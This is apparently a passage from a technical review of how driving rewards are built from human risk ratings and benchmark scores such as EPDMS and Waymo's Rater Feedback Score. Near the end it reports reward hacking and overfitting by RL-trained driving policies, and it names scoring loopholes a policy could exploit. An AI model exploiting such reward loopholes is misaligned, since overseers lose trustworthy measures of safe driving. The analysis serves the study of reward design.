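But the viewers were not always too cautious. One of the four straight stretches had the lowest road score of all 13 locations, but another, where the road narrows and has no shoulder, had the second highest, and the drivers may have been too relaxed there. Across all the locations, the viewers' ratings correlated with the road scores at 0.53, the passengers' at 0.37 and the drivers' at 0.28. With only 13 locations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and none of these does, so the study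 is too small to show which group judges risk best.

Starkey and Charlton think drivers felt safer because they were in control and could slow down. Control may not be the only cause, since the drivers and passengers spent over two hours on the road and the viewers saw only short excerpts. In the 2014 study, people also rated roads as riskier in photographs than in videos, and riskier in videos than when they drove them. But the ranking of scenes changed little, with a correlation of 0.93 between photographs and videos of 12 scenes.

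Being in control of a car may also affect how cautiously people want it to be driven. Starkey and Charlton describe a 1999 experiment by Horswill and McKenna, who showed people footage from the driver's seat and asked what speed they would choose. People who imagined driving chose speeds about 10 km/h faster than the footage showed, while those who imagined being a passenger chose about 6 km/h faster. This suggests that people might want an automated car to drive a little more slowly than they would themselves, although the participants were not judging automated cars.

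Developers may have good reasons to respect such a preference. But if they record it as a judgement of risk, the reward model cannot distinguish a speed that passengers dislike from one that endangers someone.

### Replacing raters with a vision model

A model that can interpret images could rate scenes far more cheaply than people can. In *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test*, Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4V rate the 210 Karlsruhe images. Asking the same question repeatedly brought the answers closer to the human scores, as did combining answers to differently worded questions. Adding object-detection measures further raised the correlation with the human scores to 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the formula based on people, box size and speed.

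GPT-4V dates from 2023 and much stronger models have since replaced it, so newer models could exceed its correlation of 0.83. A higher correlation would not remove the main difficulty, because Driessen and colleagues scored the model on how well it matched people, including their mistakes. Repeating the question, like adding more raters, averages out only random variation.

Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of the ratings. A model that scored every scene 20 points too high could still correlate perfectly with people's ratings, but a penalty that applies above a fixed threshold would apply too often. Replacing labelers with a model therefore makes most sense when the developer wants to know how risky a scene will feel. To learn how dangerous it is, the developer needs to check the model's ratings against crash records or physics, just as they would check people's ratings.

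### Calculating perceived risk from motion

Some researchers calculate perceived risk from the movements of the vehicles. He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, base their model on how hard it would be to avoid a collision. They call it PCAD, for potential collision avoidance difficulty. Its inputs are the position, velocity and acceleration of the car and of one other vehicle, and it works in four steps:

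1. Adjust both velocities to what a driver might perceive. The model adds a little for acceleration, and then an "imaginary" velocity that moves the vehicles towards each other, to allow for sudden manoeuvres and imprecise control.
2. Check whether the vehicles are on a collision course. They are if the other vehicle stays in the same direction from the car while getting closer.
3. Find the smallest change in the car's velocity, by braking, steering or both, that would take it off the collision course.
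4. Multiply the size of this change by a weight that rises with the car's speed, because faster crashes are more severe.

Suppose a car at 60 km/h is 50 metres behind another at 30 km/h, and both are 2 metres wide. If we ignore the adjustments in the first step, the rear car would hit the front one in six seconds. To miss it, the rear car has to move 2 metres sideways in that time, which takes a sideways velocity of about 0.3 metres per second. With a gap of 10 metres, it has only 1.2 seconds and needs a sideways velocity of about 1.7 metres per second. The difficulty is roughly five times as great, although the cars' speeds are the same.

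He and colleagues tested PCAD on two sets of ratings, one for simulated motorway merges and one for obstacles that suddenly appeared in front of a car. In both, the model explained about 90 per cent of the variation in average ratings between events (adjusted R² of 0.90). It predicted individual ratings much less well, with a typical error of about 2.3 points on a ten-point scale. Without the model's allowance for uncertainty, the adjusted R² for the merges fell from 0.90 to 0.58.

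A much simpler formula, using only the gap and the other car's braking, also reached 0.90 on the merges, but only 0.38 on the obstacles, which could appear to the side. In an earlier version of the formula that included the raters' characteristics, ratings fell by about 0.4 points for every ten years of holding a licence, and women's ratings were about 0.5 points higher than men's.

He and colleagues suggest using PCAD as a penalty when an automated car plans its path. One clear advantage over the formula fitted to the Karlsruhe images is that going faster in the same situation raises the risk score. But this effect of speed is mostly assumed, because speeds varied so little in the merging data that very different weights for speed fitted almost equally well. The tests also covered only one other vehicle at a time. At a motorway merge, braking could lower the score for the car ahead while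 a lorry closes in from behind.

### How perceived risk rises and falls

A single rating per clip doesn't show how the sense of danger changes from one second to the next. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to recover these changes. They showed 2,164 licensed drivers six-second clips of simulated motorway scenes and asked them to rate the most dangerous moment in each clip from 0 to 10. The 105 scenes covered four situations: the car ahead brakes hard, another car merges in front and then brakes hard, a car in the next lane moves across, or the automated car itself merges into dense traffic.

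To turn the ratings into curves, the researchers assumed that perceived risk rises quickly and falls slowly after scripted moments, such as when another car starts to brake. A program then adjusted the height of each rise until the curve's peak in each clip came close to the rating. They trained a neural network to predict the curves from the vehicles' motion. On scenes held back from training, its average error was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 for PCAD.

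While perceived risk was rising, signs of conflict, such as closing speed and the braking needed to avoid a crash, had more influence on the network's predictions. At medium risk, they made up 58 per cent of the influence, compared with 43 per cent when risk was steady. While risk was falling, distance and speed had more influence. These figures describe how the network makes its predictions, and the researchers caution against treating them as direct evidence of what happens in people's brains.

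The timing of the curves is less certain than the ratings. The curves take their shape from an earlier simulator study in which people pressed a sensor harder as they felt more at risk. In the PCAD paper, He and colleagues called the timing of those responses unreliable, because people pressed in a fixed pattern regardless of the risk at that moment. The curves closely matched nine other scenes, but those scenes came from the same study.

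The ratings also look more consistent than they were, because the researchers dropped a person's ratings for a scene if those ratings did not follow the group's pattern closely enough. Each participant rated 84 clips, so this screening must have removed about 22 per cent of the ratings. Some of the people whose ratings were dropped were probably not paying attention, but others may have seen a danger that the majority missed.

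The difference between peak and average risk is a more practical problem for reward learning. In one clip, the automated car followed another closely throughout, and perceived risk stayed at 5.4. In another, the car ahead braked suddenly, and perceived risk peaked at 5.1 but averaged only 2.8. People who rate the most dangerous moment give the two clips nearly the same number, even though total perceived risk over the six seconds is about 32 in the first and 17 in the second. A reward model that treats each rating as a total, as in the method Metz and colleagues describe, would penalise close following only about half as heavily as sudden braking, relative to the total perceived risk in each clip.

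## Driving scores checked against human verdicts

People's judgements can test a driving score as well as train one. If nearly everyone agrees that one drive is better than another, a score that ranks them the other way round is wrong, and a developer can find the error before training a policy on that score. Knox and colleagues checked hand-written rewards this way in 2021. Later researchers have done the same with EPDMS, the score used by the second version of the NAVSIM benchmark.

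### Crashing, parking and arriving

Nine of the publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed gave enough detail to calculate the total reward for two simple scenarios. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

A second test measures how much risk of crashing a reward accepts. It adds a third drive, in which the car arrives safely, and finds the *indifference point*. This is the probability p of arriving at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

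G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose the total reward for a drive, G, is 10 if the car arrives, 0 if it stays parked and −90 if it crashes. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 10p − 90(1 − p) = 0, so p = 0.9. Under this reward, the car should drive if p is above 0.9 and stay parked if it is below. At p = 0.9, the car completes an average of nine trips for each crash. If the route is 1 km long and crashes happen halfway, it covers 9.5 km per collision.

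The ratio between the crash penalty of −90 and the reward of 10 sets the accepted risk. To require a million kilometres per collision on the same route, the penalty would have to be about −10 million.

Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the drunk drivers' crash risk by multiplying the risk for that age group by 37. One of the nine rewards was written for a racing game. The rewards date from 2017 to 2020, so these results don't describe current systems.

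Heavier crash penalties could stop a car from learning to drive. Early in training it crashes often, so staying parked is its best option, and it may never get enough practice to improve. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The leniency is then temporary, and the final reward still reflects how much risk people accept.

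### Testing a learned reward for risk

Knox and colleagues note that developers can apply these checks to learned rewards too. The reward model scores each step of the three drives, the tester adds up the scores for each drive, and the same equation gives p. A Bradley-Terry reward has an arbitrary zero point, but moving it doesn't change p if the drives are equally long, because all three totals shift by the same amount. A crash usually ends a drive early, though, so the tester also has to decide what reward to assign to the rest of the trip.

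A reward fitted only to comparisons of these outcomes would probably fail the test. Suppose 80 per cent of labelers prefer arriving to staying parked, and 99 per cent prefer staying parked to crashing. The best-fitting reward gaps are 1.39 and 4.60, so driving breaks even with staying parked at one crash for every 3.3 successful trips, or one every 3.8 km on the 1 km route. If only one labeler in a million preferred the crash, the second gap would be 13.8, and driving would still break even at one crash every 10.5 km. The crash penalty stays small even when labels are nearly unanimous, because the gap grows with the logarithm of the odds.

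A developer could avoid approving policies that crash far too often by asking people to compare explicit chances of crashing, or by setting the crash penalty separately, using accident data.

### How EPDMS scores a path

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) defines the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS) by nine sub-scores, which a program calculates from a map and the positions of other road users over four seconds.

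| Sub-score | What it checks | Values | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision for which the car is at fault | 0, ½ or 1 | Multiplies the total |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | 0 or 1 | Multiplies the total |
| DDC | Driving in the legal direction | 0, ½ or 1 | Multiplies the total |
| TLC | Obeying traffic lights | 0 or 1 | Multiplies the total |
| EP | Progress along the route | 0 to 1 | Weight 5 |
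| TTC | No imminent collision | 0 or 1 | Weight 5 |
| LK | Keeping to the lane | 0 or 1 | Weight 2 |
| HC | Smooth motion | 0 or 1 | Weight 2 |
| EC | Consistent motion between successive plans | 0 or 1 | Weight 2 |

Without a correction for human behaviour, the formula is

EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

A collision for which the car is fully at fault reduces the total score to zero, however good the rest of the drive was. The car fails lane keeping if it stays more than 0.5 metres from the lane centre for more than two seconds. Progress is the distance the car covers divided by the distance the rule-based planner PDM-Closed would cover, capped at 1.

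These rules would wrongly penalise the car that slows down and swings out around the van and the half-hidden pedestrian. Suppose it covers half the planner's distance and fails lane keeping, but gets full marks for everything else. Its score is (2.5 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2)/16, or 0.72. If the program also treats crossing the centre line as driving in the wrong direction, the score falls to 0.36 or zero. A car that passes at 40 km/h without leaving its lane can score a perfect 1, as long as the pedestrian stays where she is.

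To reduce such penalties, Cao and colleagues added a filter that ignores a violation if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule in the same scene. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), the filter applies only when the human's sub-score is exactly zero. If the recorded driver also swung out and failed lane keeping, the slow car's score would rise from 0.72 to 0.84. The filter would leave the remaining penalty, for progress, in place because the human's progress sub-score would be above zero.

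The filter also depends on what one recorded driver did. If that driver waited behind the van, a car that sensibly pulls out around it still gets the penalty. If the driver drifted out of the lane for no good reason, every car that does so in that scene avoids the penalty. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may hide important failures, since people don't always drive safely.

To validate the benchmark, Cao and colleagues compared its scores for 83 planning programs with scores from closed-loop simulation, and the two correlated at 0.89. But the comparison left out lane keeping, traffic lights and consistency between plans, because the simulator could not score them in a closed loop. It therefore gives no evidence that the lane-keeping penalty is justified. The simulator's score is also based on a set of rules rather than human verdicts.

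### Why human drivers lose points

If EPDMS matched human judgement, skilled human drivers should score close to 1. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the human drives in NAVSIM averaged 0.92 on the training split and 0.90 on the test split. The paper focuses on lane keeping and progress, where drivers lost points for briefly moving out of their lane or holding back.

Judging by the average sub-scores on the test split, slower progress accounts for roughly four of the missing ten points, traffic lights for about three, and lane keeping and comfort for about one and a half each. Song and colleagues treat the traffic-light average of 0.97 as nearly perfect, but that sub-score multiplies the whole score, so small losses there matter.

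Their formula leaves out the human filter, and the averages give 0.90 only without it. With the filter, the same rough arithmetic would give human drivers about 0.96, with almost all the lost points coming from progress. The audit's criticism of lane keeping therefore applies mainly to the unfiltered score, while its criticism of progress applies to both versions.

Published EPDMS results don't all use the same version of the scoring program, so comparisons between papers can be misleading unless both used the same one. *DriveFuture* (2026) separately reports scores from before and after a fix to the filter, and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) uses a corrected program that recalculates the total after filtering.

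### Leaving the lane and holding back

A low score for a human driver doesn't prove the score is wrong, because the human may have driven badly. Song and colleagues therefore paired human paths with alternatives from a fixed library and had an annotator pick the better path in each pair. They chose two kinds of pair in which they expected EPDMS to be wrong.

In the *lane-progress* pairs, one path kept to the lane and the other left it but scored at least 0.2 higher on the progress sub-score. The path that left the lane was the human's in some pairs and the alternative in others. The annotator preferred the human path in 608 of 663 test pairs (92 per cent).

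EPDMS often ranks these pairs wrongly because of its weights. A trajectory that fails lane keeping loses 2 points out of 16, the same as for a 0.4 drop in the progress sub-score. When a driver moves out to pass a stopped vehicle, an alternative that stays in the lane therefore gets the higher unfiltered score unless its progress sub-score is more than 0.4 lower.

In the *progress-only* pairs, the human path scored 0.75 or less for progress, the alternative scored at least 0.2 higher, and both had perfect scores for everything else. The annotator preferred the human path in 304 of 503 pairs. EPDMS always ranks the alternative higher in these pairs, because only progress differs, so it disagreed with the annotator 60 per cent of the time.

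A rule that slower is always better would not work either, since it would have been wrong in the other 199 pairs and would often approve unnecessary delay. Whether a driver was sensibly careful or needlessly slow depends on the scene, so a reward that always penalises lost progress would often punish justified caution. Even a human driver's choice to hold back is weak evidence that holding back was right.

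The 60 per cent figure is also uncertain. Sampling error alone gives it a range of about 56 to 65 per cent, and the paper's main author assigned all the test labels. Another annotator with a different idea of normal driving could have labelled some cases differently.

### How DriveCritic learned to choose

Song and colleagues trained a model, DriveCritic, to make the same choices and replace the fixed rules. It is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model that takes images and text. DriveCritic receives three camera views, a map of each path, the car's speed, acceleration and driving command, and the sub-scores for lane keeping and progress. It then writes out its reasoning and picks a path.

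Training had two stages. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-5 received 1,100 pairs with the correct answers and wrote an explanation for each pair, which DriveCritic learned to imitate. In the second, a variant of GRPO rewarded the model for choosing the labelled path and using the right answer format. Accuracy on the test pairs rose from 48.0 per cent before training to 64.5 per cent after the first stage and 76.0 per cent after the second. Reinforcement learning without the first stage lowered accuracy slightly, to 46.4 per cent.

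EPDMS agreed with the annotator on 41.4 per cent of the pairs, and GPT-5, without extra training, agreed on 55.2 per cent. Song and colleagues picked pairs on which they expected EPDMS to fail, so its low agreement rate doesn't mean that it is usually wrong about driving.

A better comparison is with a rule that always picks the human path. It would agree with 912 of the 1,166 labels, or 78.2 per cent, which is slightly more than DriveCritic does. DriveCritic isn't told which path is the human's, so it can't apply this rule directly. But if paths from the fixed library fit the road less naturally, it could learn to recognise the human one and get most answers right without judging risk. This would be causal confusion, which the overall accuracy can't rule out.

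DriveCritic also changed its answer in about 18 per cent of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths. Its accuracy stayed almost the same, so these reversals don't show up in the overall figure. For a policy trained on DriveCritic's choices, some of the reward would depend on which path came first in the pair.

### The labels behind the accuracy figure

The annotator had more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving, refined a written guideline during the labelling, and then checked that all the labels followed it. This makes the labels more consistent but doesn't show that other people would agree with them. Song and colleagues did not measure agreement between annotators, and they warn that the labels may be biased. They also discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge, so the 76 per cent accuracy applies only to the clearer cases.

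The training labels are less reliable than the test labels. Song and colleagues assumed that the human path was better in all 2,626 lane-progress pairs. For the 1,938 progress-only pairs, GPT-5 chose which path was better, following instructions based on the annotator's guideline. GPT-5 matched the annotator on 82 per cent of the test labels. If the training pairs resemble the test pairs, the annotator would have disagreed with about 220 of the assumed labels and 350 of GPT-5's, or roughly one training label in eight.

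The assumption about lane-progress pairs also introduces a systematic error. The human's driving is labelled as better in every such pair, so the model cannot learn from these pairs to recognise when a human driver left the lane unwisely.

### DriveJudge and the choice of rules

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rules but uses a model to choose which ones apply in each scene. Given the scene and the path, the model marks each of seven rules as useful or questionable. Ordinary programs calculate the scores for the useful rules, and a version of the EPDMS formula combines them. Beside a broken-down truck, for instance, the model can drop the lane-keeping rule and keep the collision rule. Unlike Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, which compares a path with paths that people have already scored, this method needs no human ratings for each new scene.

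Dropping rules can remove a false penalty, but it can't penalise a danger that no rule measures. In the van example, dropping lane keeping raises the slow car's score to 0.82, and dropping progress as well raises it to 1. The car that passes at 40 km/h also scores 1, because none of the remaining rules measures the risk that the pedestrian will step out.

To train the model, Sun and colleagues collected clips in which human drivers had low rule-based scores and asked people whether the driving was reasonable. The annotators labelled 10,732 segments, which the researchers divided into 33,577 two-second windows. Only 15.3 per cent of the windows counted as failures, so people usually thought the driving was fine despite its low score. This is broader evidence of false penalties than DriveCritic's test set, but it covers only human driving, and an automated policy might make stranger mistakes.

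Sun and colleagues turned these verdicts into training labels. If people approved a clip but a rule scored it below a set threshold, they labelled that rule as one the model should ignore. This makes sense if the rule was too strict, but it also applies to the collision rules, even though the model's instructions describe those as always critical. If the annotators missed a hazard that a collision rule had detected, the label would train the model to switch off a correct warning.

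On 1,083 test clips, DriveJudge scored a randomly chosen reasonable drive higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.7 per cent for EPDMS. At the best of the three cut-offs tested, it classified 84.0 per cent of the clips correctly. Approving every clip would have been correct 76.7 per cent of the time, so the improvement of 7.3 percentage points is useful but smaller than the accuracy figure alone suggests.

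For eight planning models, switching from EPDMS to DriveJudge raised every score by about six or seven points but barely changed their order. Two neighbouring models, separated by 0.001, swapped places. The choice of score matters little for ranking these models, though it could matter more in training, where the reward depends on comparing individual paths. Sun and colleagues suggest using DriveJudge as a reward but haven't tested this, and they ran no closed-loop tests.

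### The pairs that DriveJudge left out

DriveJudge also chose between paired paths from the DriveCritic test set. The larger of its two versions agreed with the labels on 82.8 per cent of the pairs, compared with 76.3 per cent for DriveCritic. Sun and colleagues used only 862 of the original 1,166 pairs for this test, removing those they considered ambiguous, such as a choice between creeping forward and standing still.

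Sun and colleagues also describe the labels differently, as the work of GPT-4 with human checks. Song and colleagues write that their main author labelled the entire test set and that GPT-5 labelled only part of the training set. Their account is more likely to be right, because they made the dataset and because their 82 per cent accuracy for GPT-5 would mean little if a GPT model had also produced the test labels. Sun and colleagues cite the same GPT-4 report as their source for GPT-5, so they may have confused the two models and applied the description of the training labels to the test set. But the two papers share two authors and neither explains the difference, so this is an inference.

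The removed pairs matter more for judging caution. Sun and colleagues report that choosing whichever path is closer to the human's is 70.53 per cent accurate. This method always picks the human path, so the annotator must have preferred that path in 608 of the 862 remaining pairs. The annotator had preferred it in 912 of the original 1,166. If nobody changed the labels, the annotator had therefore preferred the human path in all 304 removed pairs.

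That is exactly the number of progress-only pairs in which the slower human path won. The EPDMS figures also fit this explanation. EPDMS always scores the faster path higher in progress-only pairs, so it would have got all 304 wrong. Removing them would raise its accuracy from 41.4 to about 56.0 per cent, close to the 56.5 per cent that Sun and colleagues report.

If this reading is correct, the faster path wins in every remaining progress-only pair, so a score that always favours speed would get all of them right. Many of the removed pairs may have been too close to call, but the 82.8 per cent would still give no evidence that DriveJudge can recognise when, with all the other rules satisfied, a driver was right to make less progress.

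The same filtering removed 967 of the 4,564 training pairs. If it followed the same pattern there, DriveJudge's reinforcement learning would also have used few or no comparisons in which holding back was the better choice for a reason the other rules don't measure.

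## Waymo's human-rated trajectories and the rewards built on them

Waymo's benchmark for rare events makes human ratings part of the score, whereas EPDMS calculates its score from rules and people can only check it afterwards. In each test scene, labelers rate three possible paths, and a formula scores any other plan by how closely it follows one of them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset and the formula, called the Rater Feedback Score (RFS). Several teams have since used RFS as a reward.

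RFS is a formula rather than a model fitted to the ratings, so it is not a reward model in the usual sense. It works only in scenes that people have rated, so it cannot mis-score plans on new streets, as a fitted model can. But it still has to score every plan that falls between or beyond the three rated paths, and the policy still has to apply what it learns to new streets.

### From millions of miles to three paths

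The dataset has 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long. Waymo assigned 2,037 to training, 479 to validation and 1,505 to a test whose ratings it keeps hidden, so only the validation ratings are available for training. (The later conference version of *WOD-E2E* calls the dataset Rare-E2E.)

To find rare events, Waymo searched its driving logs with rules and a language model, and people then removed the ordinary scenes. In a trial on 6.4 million miles, the search kept 0.1 per cent of the distance and people kept about 30 per cent of that, leaving about 0.03 per cent of the total. The benchmark's web page, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives 0.003 per cent, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

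Human ratings make sense for such scenes because other scoring methods work badly on them. A program cannot easily calculate the time to collision with a flock of birds. A rule against leaving the road would penalise a car that swerves partly onto the verge to avoid a crash. Scoring a trajectory by its distance from the recorded drive penalises every good alternative.

A labeler first watches the whole video and picks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the cameras show the event and the car has already begun to respond, for example by braking. A motion-prediction model then generates up to 64 paths from that moment. Waymo sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and keeps a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The labelers choose three paths from this set. At least one must show appropriate driving, and the other two should show different behaviour that may be worse.

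Every candidate path begins when the recorded car is already reacting, which limits what a reward model can learn about caution from the ratings. A policy that would have slowed two seconds earlier, as soon as it saw a van hiding part of the pavement, gets no credit for doing so.

### What a fault costs

Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving. The deductions add up, and labelers may take off more when several faults occur together. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible path.

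Under these rules, a path loses as many points for braking that is both needless and inefficient as for a near miss. Taken literally, the rules would also give 8 points to a path whose only fault is a collision. In practice, a collision often also involves a late reaction or a broken traffic law, and labelers can then deduct more. Many of the lowest-ranked paths scored below 6, which requires at least three separate faults or an extra deduction.

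The weights imply a price for caution. Suppose a pedestrian by a parked van steps out with probability p, and labelers judge each path by what happens in the recording. Braking costs 1 point if she stays put and nothing if she steps out. Keeping speed costs 2 points if she steps out. Braking then has the better expected score only if

1 − p < 2p

so p has to be above one third. If labelers also mark the braking as inefficient, p has to be above one half. Even if hitting her cost all 10 points, braking would pay only when she steps out more than once in 11 times, and a careful driver would brake for much smaller risks than that.

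Labelers can avoid this by accepting any braking that was reasonable before the outcome was known. But under the rule they have to mark down "overly conservative" braking, and they must decide what counts as overly conservative.

### How the formula scores a plan

RFS compares a plan with each rated path at two points, 3 and 5 seconds into the future. Each of these points on the rated path has a *trust region* around it, a rectangle within which the plan counts as following that path. At full size, it allows an error of 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. The allowance along the road is larger because cameras measure depth imprecisely.

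At lower speeds the rectangle shrinks. Its scale is 0.5 below 1.4 metres per second and rises in a straight line to 1 at 11 metres per second. Let s be the path's rating and e the plan's error divided by the allowed error, using whichever direction gives the larger value. The plan's score against that path is

s · 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

A plan inside the trust region gets the path's full rating. The score falls quickly outside the region, to a tenth of the rating when the error is twice the allowance. In Xu and colleagues' version, the program takes the best of the three scores at each point, averages the two points and raises any result below 4 to 4.

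Suppose the best path has 10 points and starts at 6.2 metres per second, about 22 km/h. The scale is 0.75, so the allowance along the road is 3 metres at 3 seconds and 5.4 metres at 5 seconds. A more cautious plan is 4.5 metres short of the path at the first point and 6.48 metres short at the second:

- At 3 seconds, e = 4.5/3 = 1.5, and the score is 10 · 0.1^0.5 = 3.16.
- At 5 seconds, e = 6.48/5.4 = 1.2, and the score is 10 · 0.1^0.2 = 6.31.

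The average is 4.74, just above the floor of 4. A plan that went too far by the same distances would also get 4.74, although it might hit someone. A plan that went 3 metres too far at both points would get the full 10. Scoring both directions equally reflects risk poorly, because stopping 3 metres early and stopping 3 metres late beside a pedestrian have very different consequences.

The cautious plan would score higher if one of the other two paths were also slow. If labelers gave that path a 9 because it braked needlessly, a plan inside its trust region would also get a 9. The penalty for caution therefore depends partly on which three paths the labelers picked.

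### Two versions of the floor

Waymo's web page describes a slightly different formula, which matches the plan to the nearest rated path, whereas Xu and colleagues take the highest score. A plan that lies inside two trust regions can therefore score differently under the two versions. The web page's formula also applies the floor of 4 only to plans outside all the trust regions. *NTR* (2026), which presents a planner tested on the benchmark, also describes the nearest-path version.

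The difference in the floor matters when RFS is used as a reward. Suppose a policy proposes three plans for a scene. Plan A follows a path rated 10, plan B is sensible but unlike any rated path, and plan C follows a path rated 2 because it nearly hits someone. If the floor applies to every plan, the scores are 10, 4 and 4. GRPO, a training method that compares plans within a group, converts these scores into advantages of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so it discourages the sensible plan as much as the dangerous one. Under the web page's wording, plan C would score 2, and training would discourage it more than plan B.

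### How a sound plan can lose points

Xu and colleagues show a case in which a cautious plan lost points. A cyclist approaches from the left, and the best-rated paths go straight on at moderate speed. The model's plan was much slower, so its score decayed. They present this as the formula working properly, and it may be, since the slow plan could have held up traffic for no reason. But the formula would have given the same score if slowing had been just as safe and sensible, because it only measures distance from the rated paths.

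Xu and colleagues did not measure how often sound plans lose points, so the other causes are inferred from their method. Labelers judge each path against the recorded future, in which other road users do not react to the path. If the car brakes harder on that path than it did in the recording, a lorry behind may appear to drive into it. The labeler could then deduct 2 points for a collision that a real lorry driver would probably have avoided by braking.

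Labelers also have more information than the car had. They can move back and forth through the video, and their screen shows the map and marks the other road users. A labeler who has seen that nobody came out from behind a van may call the car's braking needless, although the car did not have that information when it braked. Hindsight bias would strengthen this tendency.

### Perfect scores for dangerous plans

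The clearest published evidence of error concerns bad plans that were not penalised. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) examines plans that scored a perfect 10 and came from strong planning models. In one scene, the recorded car yields to a cyclist on the left, but the model's plan does not. The plan scored 10 because it followed a path that labelers had rated 10, and that path does not yield either. In another scene, a plan that heads for the edge of the road also scored 10. The paper attributes this to the formula's reliance on distance, which can fail on sharply curved paths.

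These two errors need different remedies. If the cyclist was in danger, the labelers misjudged the path, and someone would have to rate it again. Fixing the error at the road edge requires a stricter formula. These cases were chosen to make the paper's point, so they show that such errors occur but not how common they are.

Xu and colleagues do not report how well the labelers agreed with each other. Two careful labelers could disagree about whether braking was needless, so that one gives the path a 9 and the other a 10. Such disagreements matter less when scores are averaged over 1,505 test scenes than in training, where the policy is rewarded one scene at a time and a mistaken rating rewards the wrong plan whenever that scene comes up.

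### What Poutine gained from the ratings

The winning score in Waymo's 2025 challenge came from a policy trained on RFS. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) first trained a small vision-language model to predict paths, using 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan (the CoVLA dataset) and 11 hours of Waymo's rare events. They then applied GRPO to the 479 rated validation scenes. The policy proposed eight plans for each scene, and each plan's reward was its RFS plus a small term that checked the output format.

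Xu and colleagues compare Poutine with two other entries built on models from the same Qwen2.5 family. They conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the test score.

| Policy | Reward in reinforcement learning | Driving data | RFS on the hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | RFS | WOD-E2E and CoVLA | 7.986 |
| Poutine before reinforcement learning | None | WOD-E2E and CoVLA | 7.91 |
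| HMVLM | None | WOD-E2E | 7.736 |
| AutoVLA | Distance from the recorded drive | WOD-E2E, nuPlan and nuScenes | 7.556 |

The comparison does not support that conclusion well. The three policies differ in their driving data, their prompts and the captions explaining the driving. Poutine beats AutoVLA by 0.43, but it was already 0.35 ahead before it was trained with any reward. HMVLM also beats AutoVLA without any reinforcement learning, so the reward cannot explain the whole ranking.

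Poutine's before-and-after comparison is better evidence because only the last stage of training differs. Training on RFS raised the score by about 0.08 points. Changes to the earlier training made a larger difference on the validation scenes, where leaving out the Japanese driving lowered the score from 8.12 to 7.95 and leaving out the written explanations lowered it to 7.94. In a separate run, Rowe and colleagues trained on 416 of the rated scenes and tested on the other 63. RFS also rose on those 63, so the policy had not merely memorised its training scenes.

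Testing whether RFS is a better reward than distance would require training the same policy twice and changing only the reward. Some teams combine the two rewards. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) supplements the RFS reward with a term for distance from the recorded drive, so that one policy can also learn from datasets without ratings. That term may keep the policy from behaving oddly, but it also brings back some of the penalty on good alternatives that RFS was meant to remove.

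### When training outruns the ratings

A few hundred rated scenes are easy to overfit. In the most informative test of this, Lu, Huang and colleagues at the carmaker Li Auto and its academic partners (*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained policies on 338 rated sequences and tested them on another 100. All the policies used RFS or a variant of it as their reward, but their gains on the unseen sequences ranged from 0.043 for a retrained AutoVLA to 0.515 for the team's own policy, DIAL.

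Even DIAL improved much more on scenes it had trained on. Its score over all 438 sequences rose from 7.369 to 8.631. If this score is a simple average, the training scenes gained about 1.5 points, nearly three times as much as the unseen ones.

DIAL's main idea is to make the policy propose more varied plans. A policy trained on one recorded drive per scene tends to propose small variations of that drive, so the plans get nearly the same RFS and GRPO has little to compare. Lu and colleagues ask the policy for two plans for each of eight intentions, including slowing down, speeding up and changing lanes. Versions in which all 16 plans shared a single intention had best scores between 7.73 and 7.99 on unseen scenes, compared with 8.21 for DIAL, and got worse with further training. In one, RFS on the training scenes kept rising to 8.156 while RFS on the unseen scenes fell.

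Lu and colleagues call this divergence a sign of reward hacking. It is certainly overfitting, which shows up as a falling score on unseen scenes. A flaw in the formula that a policy could exploit everywhere would be harder to notice, because RFS would rise on unseen scenes too. Only new ratings or a different test would expose it.

They identify two such flaws. RFS doesn't score the plan between the 3-second and 5-second points, so the path can drift there. It also takes the best match among the rated paths, so a policy can score well by matching whichever highly rated path is easiest to follow. Their training reward therefore scores the plan at every second from 1 to 5 and replaces the best match with a weighted sum over all three paths that gives higher-rated paths more weight.

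Scoring every second did not help on its own. Its best score on unseen scenes was 7.965, compared with 7.990 for standard RFS. But Lu and colleagues ran the final test with standard RFS, which cannot detect drift between its two points, so scoring every second may have improved the driving without improving the score. Using the weighted sum alone raised the score to 8.147. All these results are probably slightly too high, because the best setting and stopping point were picked using the same 100 sequences.

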